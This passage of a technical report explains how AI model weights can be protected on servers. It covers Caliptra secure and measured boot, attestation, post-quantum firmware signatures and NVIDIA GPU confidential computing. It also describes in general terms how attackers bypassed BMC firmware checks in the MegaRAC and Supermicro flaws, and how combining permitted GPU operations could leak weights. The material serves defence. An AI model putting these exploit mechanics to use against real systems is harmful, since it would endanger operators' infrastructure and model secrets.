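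A signature check alone can't block old firmware with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. Each release therefore has a security version number, and the fuses hold a minimum that can only go up. Caliptra won't start firmware below that minimum. The specification requires room for at least 64 increases, which manufacturers are expected to use sparingly. A manufacturer can turn this protection off permanently, for example because another component on the board handles it.

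### Refusing code and recording it

Secure boot refuses to run code without a valid signature. Measured boot hashes each component before it runs and records the hash, whether or not the component is acceptable, so that another party can judge the record. Suppose a server starts a correctly signed hypervisor that was found last week to have a serious flaw. Secure boot lets it run because the signature is valid, and measured boot doesn't block it either. But the measured boot record identifies the version, so the agency's policy engine can refuse to send that server any model weights.

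Caliptra applies both methods to its own firmware. Its role in the rest of the chip depends on how the manufacturer has integrated it. In "passive" mode, the chip's other start-up code hashes each component and stores the hash in Caliptra before running the component. In "subsystem" mode, Caliptra also controls whether the other firmware may run.

The record has to be compact and hard to falsify, so Caliptra keeps it as a hash chain. Software cannot write a value of its choice to the register. It can only extend the register with a new measurement:

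new = H(old ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function, which in Caliptra is SHA-384, and ‖ means joining two strings of bits end to end. Take a server that starts a bootloader A, then a hypervisor B, then an operating system C. The register begins at zero and takes three values:

- R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(A))
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(B))
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(C))

If someone alters the hypervisor, R₁ stays the same but H(B) changes, which changes R₂. R₃ also changes, even though the operating system is untouched, because R₂ is part of its input.

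In a simplified example, the three components have the hashes 17, 42 and 63, and the altered hypervisor has the hash 43. A toy rule replaces the outer hash. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds three times the component's hash, adds 5, and keeps the last two digits.

| Register value | Original hypervisor (42) | Altered hypervisor (43) |
|---|---|---|
| After the bootloader | 56 | 56 |
| After the hypervisor | 23 | 26 |
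| After the operating system | 55 | 76 |

Order matters too. If the original operating system ran before the original hypervisor, the final value would be 33.

The toy rule is easy to defeat. After altering the hypervisor, an attacker could look for an operating system with the hash 56 instead of 63, which would bring the final value back to 55. With SHA-384, the attacker would need an input that produces one particular value out of 2³⁸⁴, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

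The machine also keeps an ordered log of the components that ran, because they can't be identified from the final value alone. A remote party recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the register. The log needs no protection because a false entry would produce a different final value.

Each component measures the next, which limits what the record can prove. A malicious hypervisor can falsify the measurement of the operating system it loads, but its own hash is already in the register. The chain also can't be trusted if anything runs unrecorded. Caliptra accepts at most eight measurements from the rest of the chip before its main firmware starts. If the chip needs more, the specification requires attestation to be disabled until the next full restart.

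### Identity in layers

A record is useful to a remote party only if it comes with a signature from a key that an attacker doesn't have. Caliptra creates its keys by the method of the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. Under DICE, each layer of firmware gets a secret computed from the previous secret and a measurement of the layer that is about to run:

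next secret = HMAC(current secret, measurement)

HMAC is a keyed hash, and nobody can feasibly reverse it to recover the earlier secret. Each layer derives a key pair from its secret, signs a certificate for the next layer's public key, and withholds its secret from that layer. Caliptra's layers are as follows.

| Key | What goes into it | What its certificate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer identity | The device secret in the fuses | The manufacturer recognises this chip |
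| Owner identity | The manufacturer layer's secret and random bits added by the owner | This chip has the owner's bits |
| First firmware | The owner layer's secret, the chip's settings and the firmware's hash | This firmware started with these settings |
| Main firmware | The first firmware's secret and the main firmware's hash | This main firmware is running |
| Reporting key | The main firmware's secret and the recorded measurements | These other components ran |

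Altered firmware has a different hash, so it gets a different secret and cannot sign as the approved version. If an attacker steals the main firmware's key through a flaw, the manufacturer can issue a corrected version without replacing the chip, and that version gets a new key that the attacker can't compute. The chip's settings also affect its identity. When engineers open a debugging port that gives deep access to the chip, Caliptra erases its secrets, and its identity then differs from that of a locked chip.

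Because the keys change with every update, data encrypted under an old key would become unreadable. Caliptra avoids this with a separate key ladder, in which the key for version 5 is a one-way function of the key for version 6. Version 6 can compute the older key and read the older data, but version 5 cannot compute the newer key. An attacker who reinstalls version 5 to exploit its flaws therefore cannot read data that an agency protected under version 6.

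The owner's layer guards against theft of the device secret in the supply chain. Someone who copies the secret before the chip reaches the agency could later use it to impersonate the chip. To prevent this, the agency has the chip burn as many as 256 random bits into its fuses on delivery and then restart, which gives the chip a new owner identity. The agency registers this identity and accepts no other for that chip. The thief cannot compute the new identity without those bits.

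The method is vulnerable during registration, because a thief who already has the device secret could try to register a forged identity in the chip's place. The CHIPS Alliance therefore warns owners against relying on the manufacturer's certificate alone at this step. An agency could connect the chip directly to the registering machine in a controlled room. The method also offers no protection if someone reads the fuses later, for example while the chip is away for repair.

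### How one machine checks another

The CHIPS Alliance gives a useful test case for attestation. Caliptra can update its own firmware without a restart, so a chip might run version A, then B, then C, where B has a known flaw. Only C is running now, but B could have done damage while it ran. To find out whether B has run since the chip last started from cold, a remote verifier takes these steps:

1. It sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
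2. The chip returns its certificates, its log and the random number, signed with the reporting key.
3. The verifier follows the certificates to a manufacturer or owner it already accepts.
4. It compares the measurements of the first firmware, and then of the main firmware, with approved values.
5. It recomputes the hash chain from the log and looks for B.
6. It checks the signature on the random number, which shows that the answer is fresh and not a recording of an earlier one.

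The verifier has to check the firmware before the log because the running firmware reads the register and reports its value. If version C is sound, it reports the value correctly. Version B could have altered other measurements held in ordinary memory, but it could not remove its own hash from the register.

Components inside a server can check each other in a similar way through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF. When a management processor checks a new network card, the two first agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The processor then fetches the card's certificates and sends a random number, and the card returns signed measurements. The two can then set up an encrypted connection. If the card contains Caliptra, the card's firmware handles the SPDM exchange and Caliptra provides the signature. GPUs can also produce signed reports.

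In many servers, the baseboard management controller (BMC) would be the natural component to run these checks. However, it is safer for a remote verifier to collect and check each component's signed report itself than to trust the BMC's summary that all cards passed. If the verifier checks the reports directly, a compromised BMC can block or delay them but cannot forge them.

### The MegaRAC flaw

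Attackers have exploited at least one serious flaw in BMC firmware, CVE-2024-54085. It affects MegaRAC, a firmware package that the American company AMI sells to many server makers. The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. It let an attacker take administrator control of the BMC without a password, and AMI rated its severity 10.0 out of 10. Models confirmed as vulnerable include HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

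The BMC offers its management service both over the network and to the server's own operating system through an internal connection. The flaw arose because the service skipped the login for requests that appeared to come from the internal side, and a remote attacker could make a request look that way. Zero trust forbids trusting a request because of where it appears to come from, and Kindervag had criticised firewalls for this mistake in 2010.

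An attacker who controls the BMC can switch the server off, make it restart endlessly, install a different operating system or damage firmware so badly that the board stops working. Putting BMCs on a separate management network, as US guidance recommends, reduces the danger considerably but doesn't remove it, because an attacker who has taken over the server's operating system can reach the BMC through the internal connection.

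On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and gave civilian agencies until 16 July to deal with it. According to Eclypsium, it was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA did not publish who had exploited it or against whom, so the listing does not show how common the attacks were. Owners had to wait for their server maker to adapt AMI's fix, and installing it meant taking servers offline.

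Antivirus and other endpoint tools miss attacks like this because they run on the main operating system, and an intruder in the separate BMC may never touch a file or process they can inspect. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks leaves the intruder in place.

Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026), a sales proposal aimed at the Pentagon, warns that malicious firmware left on a shared AI server by one user could spy on the next. Operators move these servers between teams, contractors and even classification levels. Eclypsium recommends checking the hardware after every session. That seems sensible for shared servers, though an agency with dedicated servers has less need of it.

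Even when a server's firmware is compromised, a gateway on another machine can refuse its connections, which limits where stolen weights can go. The company's larger claim, that compromised firmware makes zero-trust policies "completely ineffective", is therefore overstated. Eclypsium's product helps to find altered firmware by comparing it with a database of more than 15 million known good images. But the vulnerable MegaRAC firmware was genuine, so its hash would have matched. A scanner also needs a list of flawed versions, which can't include flaws that nobody has found yet. If the scanner gets its copy of the firmware from the BMC, it also depends on the BMC to return the real one.

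### Supermicro's signature check

Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, had a different problem. Attackers could bypass the signature check that its BMCs ran on new firmware. Researchers at NVIDIA reported the first such flaw (CVE-2024-10237), and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. In September, the security company Binarly showed that attackers could get around the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and described a related flaw in another Supermicro product (CVE-2025-6198).

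In general terms, the BMC used a list in the uploaded file to decide which regions of the firmware to hash. An attacker could replace the original content with malicious code and supply a different list that pointed to a preserved copy of the original. The firmware still passed the signature check because the BMC hashed the preserved copy instead of the code it would run.

Caliptra's format guards against this trick because the manufacturer's signature also covers the list of firmware pieces. This list, called the table of contents, gives the position, size and hash of each piece, and the signed header contains the hash of the table. Caliptra's own checking code could still have errors, but a reviewer has only a short chain of checks to examine.

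An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to exploit these flaws, so they were less urgent than MegaRAC's. They could still make an intrusion persist, because malicious firmware remains after the owner changes every password. Binarly also reported that CVE-2025-6198 let an attacker bypass the BMC's hardware root of trust, which is meant to detect altered firmware at start-up.

### Protect, detect and recover

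Under NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware resilience (Special Publication 800-193), a platform should protect its firmware from unauthorised changes, detect corruption when protection fails, and recover by restoring a sound version.

| Principle | Caliptra | MegaRAC flaw | Supermicro flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Runs only signed firmware and can reject outdated versions | The attacker gains administrator rights without a password | The update check accepts altered firmware |
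| Detect | Checks its firmware at each cold start and reports the hashes | The genuine firmware contains the flaw, so its hash is correct | One flaw also defeats the check at start-up |
| Recover | Reports a failure, after which a sound copy must come from storage or another component | Reinstalling the same version restores the flaw | Malicious firmware controls the update function that would remove it |

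Caliptra is weakest on recovery, partly by choice. The CHIPS Alliance left update and recovery out of the core design, reasoning that a person with physical access can easily defeat them wherever they are implemented. Version 2.0 offers them in an optional subsystem. With the subsystem, another component on the board, typically a BMC or similar, sends Caliptra its firmware at every start. A hacker who controls the BMC can't substitute malicious firmware, because Caliptra would reject the signature, but can keep the server from starting by withholding the firmware. For a military command that depends on the server during a crisis, an outage could be as harmful as a theft.

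Caliptra would not have prevented the MegaRAC flaw. A BMC chip with Caliptra would have found AMI's signature valid and started the firmware. Its attestation report would have identified the firmware version, though, so after March 2025 an agency could have used these reports to find every vulnerable BMC and keep those servers away from its models until it had updated their firmware.

### Flaws in signed firmware

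A valid signature is no evidence that code, including the root of trust's own code, is free of flaws. An error in Caliptra's fixed code would be especially serious because nobody can correct it in chips that have left the factory.

Outside review before manufacture is the main defence. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, examined Caliptra's fixed code and firmware for Microsoft and reported several flaws. It found another while checking the fixes and confirmed that the developers had corrected all of them by 13 October 2023. That later discovery suggests that one careful review does not find everything. The review came almost two years before version 2.0, which added the subsystem and new signature algorithms. Slides from the CHIPS Alliance (2025) list audits of the circuit design, fixed code and firmware under an Open Compute Project programme. The code is public, so anyone, including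 attackers, can look for errors.

### Whether the chip was made honestly

Attestation also assumes that the factory built the chip its designers intended. A chip with a hidden circuit could start approved firmware, hold genuine keys and produce a valid report while leaking secrets to an attacker who knows how to trigger the circuit. Such a circuit can be very small. In 2008, researchers at the University of Illinois added 1,341 logic gates to a processor design of about 1.8 million, enough to let an attacker log in to a computer that used it.

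Caliptra's specification doesn't cover fitting the design into a particular chip, the physical layout, testing after manufacture, or attacks that cut a chip open. It also leaves out the security of the production line, where a dishonest worker could do serious harm without changing any circuits. For example, if a machine outside the chip generates the device secrets, it could keep copies or give several chips the same secret. Version 2.0 lets each chip generate its own secret during manufacture. It also protects the chip's request for its first certificate, which someone on the production line could have replaced with an impostor's request in version 1.0.

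A buyer could instead compare a finished chip with its design. In 2023 a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy photographed four chips under an electron microscope and compared the images with design files that differed from the chips in 40 places. Their software found 37 of the differences. The three it missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, which was made with a 28-nanometre process.

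This is encouraging for older chips, but AI accelerators would be far harder to photograph in full because they use much finer processes and have tens of billions of transistors. Inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can test only samples and has to hope that the rest are the same. The buyer also needs the manufacturer's layout files. Caliptra's public source code is not enough, because each chip company produces its own physical layout from it.

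The Pentagon's older approach to securing chips relies on controlling who makes them. Since 2004 it has paid for access to trusted foundries in the United States, and it accredits suppliers for design, manufacture, packaging and testing. This works for specialised military parts in modest numbers, but the most advanced AI chips come mainly from TSMC, whose leading factories are in Taiwan. In 2020 Pentagon officials announced a "zero trust" approach to buying microelectronics, in which the department would use commercial factories and look for evidence that each product is sound. This is consistent with the rest of zero trust, but a finished chip is much harder to verify than a login.

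In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) combine several partial measures: lists of approved manufacturers, more than one supplier where feasible, security terms that also bind subcontractors, and tests for counterfeits and tampering. They also want a root of trust inside each accelerator, and they warn that buyers have to raise such demands while a chip is still being designed, because hardware features take years to develop.

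It is hard to judge how much of a security budget hardware tampering deserves. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips on Supermicro boards, but the companies involved denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. Few people are able to look for tampering, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that it is rare. Attackers have exploited firmware flaws, and correcting those costs much less than guarding against tampered hardware. Most agencies should correct known firmware flaws first, but an agency that expects to be a top target for a capable state has reason to spend on both.

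### Signatures that have to outlast the chip

Every step from the first signature check to the final report depends on cryptography. Until recently, most firmware signatures used RSA or elliptic curves, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge either kind. Post-quantum signatures use different mathematics designed to resist such attacks. Chips need to support them early because a server may run for ten years, and its fixed code can check only the kinds of signature its designers included.

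Caliptra 2.0 requires two kinds of signature on its firmware, so an attacker would have to forge both to get malicious firmware accepted. One uses an elliptic curve. For the other, the manufacturer sets a fuse to choose either ML-DSA or LMS. ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), while LMS relies only on hash functions.

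| | Elliptic curve | ML-DSA | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of signature | 96 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 1,620 bytes |
| Size of public key | 96 bytes | 2,592 bytes | 48 bytes |

LMS rests on the more cautious assumption, but each key in Caliptra's version can sign only 32,768 times. The signer must also keep an exact count, because using the same part of a key twice can let others forge signatures. A manufacturer that issues a few firmware releases a year can keep that count, but relying on one would be much riskier in a chip that signs reports constantly and may lose power at any moment. Caliptra uses elliptic curves and ML-DSA for the device's own keys. A remote verifier benefits from the combination only if it always checks both signatures.

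On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) advised everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's press release, which attributes part of the urgency to AI companies' discoveries about cryptography now in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

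Neither company has named the algorithms or published its methods, so outsiders cannot tell which boot signatures, if any, are affected. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The research does not lead to a practical attack, but the company is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto presents the NSA's warning as a response to this research, but the later joint statement says that the government's announcement referred to the newly found weaknesses, which it describes as unrelated to the lattice papers. The lattice result is still a good argument for using two signatures of different kinds and for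 having LMS available as an alternative.

The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so data encrypted today could be exposed if the algorithm is eventually broken. Breaking a signature algorithm, by contrast, would not undermine firmware checks made before anyone could forge a signature, so owners have until then to switch algorithms. Switching may be impossible on a chip whose fixed code accepts only the broken type of signature.

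For that reason, the NSA's advice includes identifying equipment that its owners can't update. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and an executive order has moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. An agency ordering AI servers now should ask the supplier which signatures the fixed code in each chip can check, including the chips in the BMC, network cards and storage drives. If a chip can check only an older kind of signature, no update can add a newer one, and the agency may have to replace the part well before the server wears out.

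## The accelerator: confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

A root of trust such as Caliptra can show which firmware a server started with, but it doesn't stop the server's administrators from reading the model. The accelerator has to hold the weights and the prompt in readable form while it works. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that they can be up to 10,000 times less efficient than ordinary computation. GPU confidential computing is the practical alternative. It extends the protection of a TEE from the CPU to the GPU. NVIDIA sold the first commercial version with its Hopper GPUs (such as the H100) and has extended it in the later Blackwell (such as the B200 and B300) and Rubin generations.

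### What the host can see on an ordinary GPU

The host is the server's operating system and hypervisor, and anyone who administers them. It reaches the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-in devices. The GPU makes ranges of memory addresses available to the host over this link, and the host's driver controls the GPU by reading and writing to them. The driver can also read the GPU's memory this way, so an administrator can copy a model's weights without exploiting a security flaw.

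Moving the model server into a confidential virtual machine (one that runs inside a TEE on the processor) protects the model's weights only while they are in that machine's memory. The processor encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never has. But the weights must leave this memory to reach the GPU, and with an ordinary GPU they would cross PCIe and sit in GPU memory unencrypted.

In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks most of the host's access to it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this firewall on an H100, in which a program read the entire 16-megabyte control window four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, about 8 percent of the 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent returned zero and most of the rest returned errors, but 1,042 returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA leaves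 some controls open so that the host can manage the GPU, but it hasn't published what all of them do, so outsiders can't tell whether any are dangerous.

The firewall also blocks the host from accessing the Compute Protected Region, the large part of GPU memory that holds the weights, prompts and intermediate results. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed this region, the hardware blocks that unit from any memory outside the region. NVIDIA's GPUs already had a similar rule to stop people from copying films during playback.

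### From power-on to the model's key

Suppose an agency wants to run its model on a server that another organisation administers. It encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted file to the server, and keeps the key on a separate machine called a key broker. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how an H100 starts in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the broker releases the key. Together they give this sequence:

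1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and measures the software it starts with.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. A small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's firmware before running it.
3. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine opens an SPDM session with the GPU. The two agree on a master secret and derive a separate key from it for each kind of traffic, 44 keys in all on an H100.
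4. A verifier in the virtual machine fetches the GPU's certificates, which lead from the chip's own key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for that driver and firmware and compares the measurements with them.
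6. If everything matches, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready for work.
7. When the model server needs the weights, an agent in the virtual machine sends evidence about both the processor and the GPU to the key broker. The broker has an attestation service check it against the agency's policy and approved values. That service may in turn ask NVIDIA or Intel to check the evidence from their hardware.
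8. If the evidence passes, the broker issues a token, which the agent exchanges for the key. The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights.

The broker's check protects the agency if someone has tampered with the virtual machine. Altered software could skip the comparison in step 5, but the alteration would also change the software's measurement, so the broker would withhold the key. In NIST's terms, the broker is a policy decision point that evaluates machines instead of people.

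NVIDIA supplies the root certificate, the reference values and the revocation service, so the agency has to trust NVIDIA for these as well as for the chip. The services are online, so a classified network with no internet connection would need local copies. A local revocation list would not include anything revoked since its last update.

### Where the weights and the prompt are readable

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the virtual machine cannot write directly into the GPU's protected region. Data therefore passes through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that the host can also read. The driver encrypts a block of data with a session key and puts it in the buffer. The GPU fetches the block over PCIe, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it in the protected region. Both sides also count messages, so the GPU rejects an old block if the host resends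 it.

| Place | One block of weights | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| On the way to the server | Encrypted with the agency's key | Encrypted by the analyst's laptop |
| Confidential virtual machine | Readable by software inside it; the host sees encrypted memory | Same |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | Encrypted with a session key | Same |
| GPU's protected region | Plain, behind the firewall | Plain, behind the firewall |
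| Links to other GPUs | Normally stays where it is | Partial results cross, in plain form on Hopper and encrypted on Blackwell |
| Return journey | None | The GPU encrypts the answer, the virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it again for the laptop |

The data is thus readable in the virtual machine and the GPU, and possibly in a network gateway. NVIDIA's design doesn't cover network connections between applications, so the agency has to make sure that the laptop's encrypted channel ends inside the virtual machine. If a gateway decrypts prompts to inspect them, as Kindervag's advice to inspect all traffic would suggest, the gateway's administrators can read them too.

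### One GPU, one server, one rack

Many models are too large for one GPU, so the links between GPUs also need protection. Inside a server, NVIDIA's fast link, NVLink, runs through switches that connect all the GPUs.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Firewall, memory not encrypted | Firewall; accounts of memory encryption conflict | Part of a rack-wide TEE, according to NVIDIA |
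| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| Largest protected unit | One server, eight GPUs | One server, eight GPUs | One rack, 72 GPUs and 36 processors |

NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper servers with eight GPUs to improve performance. It relies instead on giving all eight GPUs and their switches to a single customer. This keeps other customers out but doesn't protect against someone who can tap the links.

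Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, so customers can share a server. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran two confidential virtual machines side by side on a B300 server. Each had two GPUs and could see only those two. The server's GPUs can be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight. As recently as August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed confidential mode on the B200 for single GPUs only.

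Sharing makes the customer rely on Fabric Manager, software on the host that programs the switches and so determines where NVLink traffic goes. Yin and Wang point out that a virtual machine can verify its GPUs but not this software or the routes it sets. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the host could still disrupt the traffic or observe its pattern.

It is unclear whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. Chrapek and colleagues state that it does, but they had no Blackwell GPU to test. Yin and Wang describe the memory as firewalled and unencrypted, but they rely on Gu and colleagues, who studied Hopper. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) mentions encrypted GPU memory in its introduction but omits it from its detailed list of what the B200 encrypts. An agency worried about someone probing the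 memory chips should get a written answer from NVIDIA.

Rubin's main product is a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA says is in full production. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes it as the first system to extend confidential computing across an entire rack, with encryption on every internal link. That could protect models too large for one server. Such models are awkward to run on Blackwell because its confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers from GPU to network, so traffic between servers must go through each server's processor. The claims about Rubin come from NVIDIA and the trade press, and the measurements and security analysis below cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

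### What the protection costs

NVIDIA advertises that Blackwell can run models with confidential computing at up to 98 percent of their unprotected speed. Others have measured losses from almost nothing to nearly 40 percent. The last column of the table gives the loss in tokens per second compared with the same model running unprotected. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Load and settings | Loss |
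|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various batch and prompt sizes | 7.5%, falling to 4.4% as they grow |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 requests per second | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests at once, default settings | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests at once, one setting changed | 9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 64 requests at once, standard software | 39% |
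| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests at once, 256-token answers | 14% |

Both Blackwell studies come from confidential-computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, which have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures also come from single runs, made during a limited period of hardware access. The large differences in the table are still far bigger than the noise.

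Confidential mode slows the GPU's arithmetic very little. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplied large matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. However, the transfer rate from the virtual machine to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. The overall slowdown therefore depends mainly on how often a program sends data across the protected boundary, and how much.

Asad and Grunseid worked this out for the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each step can take many separate instructions. An instruction took 3.45 microseconds to send in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, which gives a simple rule:

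added time per step ≈ number of instructions × 12 microseconds

On a B200 serving eight concurrent requests with Qwen3.5-9B, each step needed about 185 instructions, for which the rule predicts roughly 2.2 milliseconds of added time. The measured step went from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and the server produced a third fewer tokens per second. The added time stays the same however many requests the GPU handles per step. If a larger batch made the step last 20 milliseconds, the same 2.3 milliseconds would add only 11 percent. Engineers can also send all of a step's instructions in one bundle, which cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

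Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to a different kind of crossing. In their profile of a B300, 1,138 small data copies accounted for nearly all the lost time, and the overhead of sending instructions did not explain the gap. The model server vLLM normally saves time by copying results while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode the copies have to queue, so trying to overlap them only adds work. Turning off this overlap recovered 57 percent of the loss. The two studies used different GPUs, models and software versions, so both explanations may be correct for the systems tested. An agency should measure its own system before buying extra servers to make up for the loss.

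A faster GPU can lose a larger percentage, because it shortens the computing time but not the crossing time. Yin and Wang saw the same software lose about 10 percent on a smaller Blackwell card, the RTX Pro 6000, and 26 percent on a B300.

When several GPUs work together, encrypting the NVLink connections between them slows the work. Better software can't remove this slowdown, but sending less data over the links reduces it. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they read a prompt and much less while they write each token of the answer, so the slowdown is proportionally smaller for long answers. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14 percent of its performance with short answers and about 3 percent with long ones. Analysts who want brief summaries of long files are close to the worst case. With 32,000-token prompts and 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5 percent when the GPUs split attention, part of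 the model's work on each prompt. Another large model, Qwen3.5-397B, lost only 1.9 percent because each GPU handled attention for its own requests. Training requires GPUs to exchange data constantly, and each training step took 11 to 24 percent longer in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

Restarts can also be slow, which matters when a command centre's server crashes. Loading GPT-OSS-120B into a confidential B300 took 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode.

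For a small model with few users, an agency may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B inside a TEE on an Intel processor and found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token when lightly loaded. The H100 matched the processor's cost per token once it handled about 128 requests together.

### What outside researchers found

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested the firewall. They also traced six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and an H100, looking for anything a hostile host could read or change.

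| Traffic | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read and change queue positions, and so might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted, but the time they take gives away something about their size |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted, but the host can see when an error occurs |
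| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Mostly encrypted, with some queue data exposed |
| Commands to erase memory | Signed but readable, and the host could tamper with the signal that erasure has finished |
| CUDA, the software that runs programs on the GPU | Unknown, because NVIDIA keeps the relevant code closed |

None of this amounts to stealing weights or prompts, and the researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. The gap in the last row worries me less than a proven leak would, but that row matters most to an agency because CUDA handles the weights, the prompts and the programs that process them.

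The researchers saw CUDA fetch encryption keys but could only infer how it used them. Their tests also predate Blackwell's encrypted links, which still need a comparable outside review.

Confidential mode also limits what security staff can see. Asad and Grunseid note that it disables detailed profiling and timing tools on the GPU, because an attacker could use them to extract secrets. Security staff then have to rely more on logs from the virtual machine, which an intruder in that machine might alter.

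### Taking the processor out of the trusted computing base

In its stated threat model, NVIDIA treats the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as hostile. It promises to keep data secret and unaltered, but not to keep the service running, since the host can always switch off the machine. It also excludes flaws in the application. NVIDIA trusts the processor's TEE and the software in the virtual machine, so an attacker who breaks either one can read the weights without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues list a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's TEEs.

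This dependence is the main complaint in the draft SL5 standard, which is meant to protect models against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell's memory isolation and its checks on code rely on the processor's TEE, when the accelerator should control both. The H100 analysis suggests that this is partly a matter of degree. The GPU's own hardware enforces the firewall against the host, but the virtual machine has the privileges to configure the GPU and decides what it runs. The draft wants an accelerator that keeps its memory closed even to a fully compromised host, and that runs only signed code, down to the individual operations that make up a model. (Commercial threat models also exclude at least some physical attacks, which the next section covers.)

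Signing code would not prevent what the draft calls composition attacks, in which someone combines permitted operations to leak data. For example, a model server needs one operation that copies numbers within GPU memory and another that sends finished answers to the processor. An attacker who controls the order of operations could copy a block of weights into the space reserved for the answer and then run the output operation. Both operations have valid signatures, and the attacker could extract the whole model by repeating them. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the attacker would normally have to take over the virtual machine first, because it issues the commands.

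The draft suggests two defences. Firmware in the accelerator could accept operations only in an approved order, or engineers could merge many operations into one program and verify that it leaks nothing, alone or in combination with others. Either should be easier for a server that runs one fixed model than for a laboratory whose researchers change their code every day. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both as an open question.

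In a design with two TEEs, like NVIDIA's, the processor decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes an alternative with a single TEE, where only the accelerator ever has the key and the processor passes along encrypted data that it can't read.

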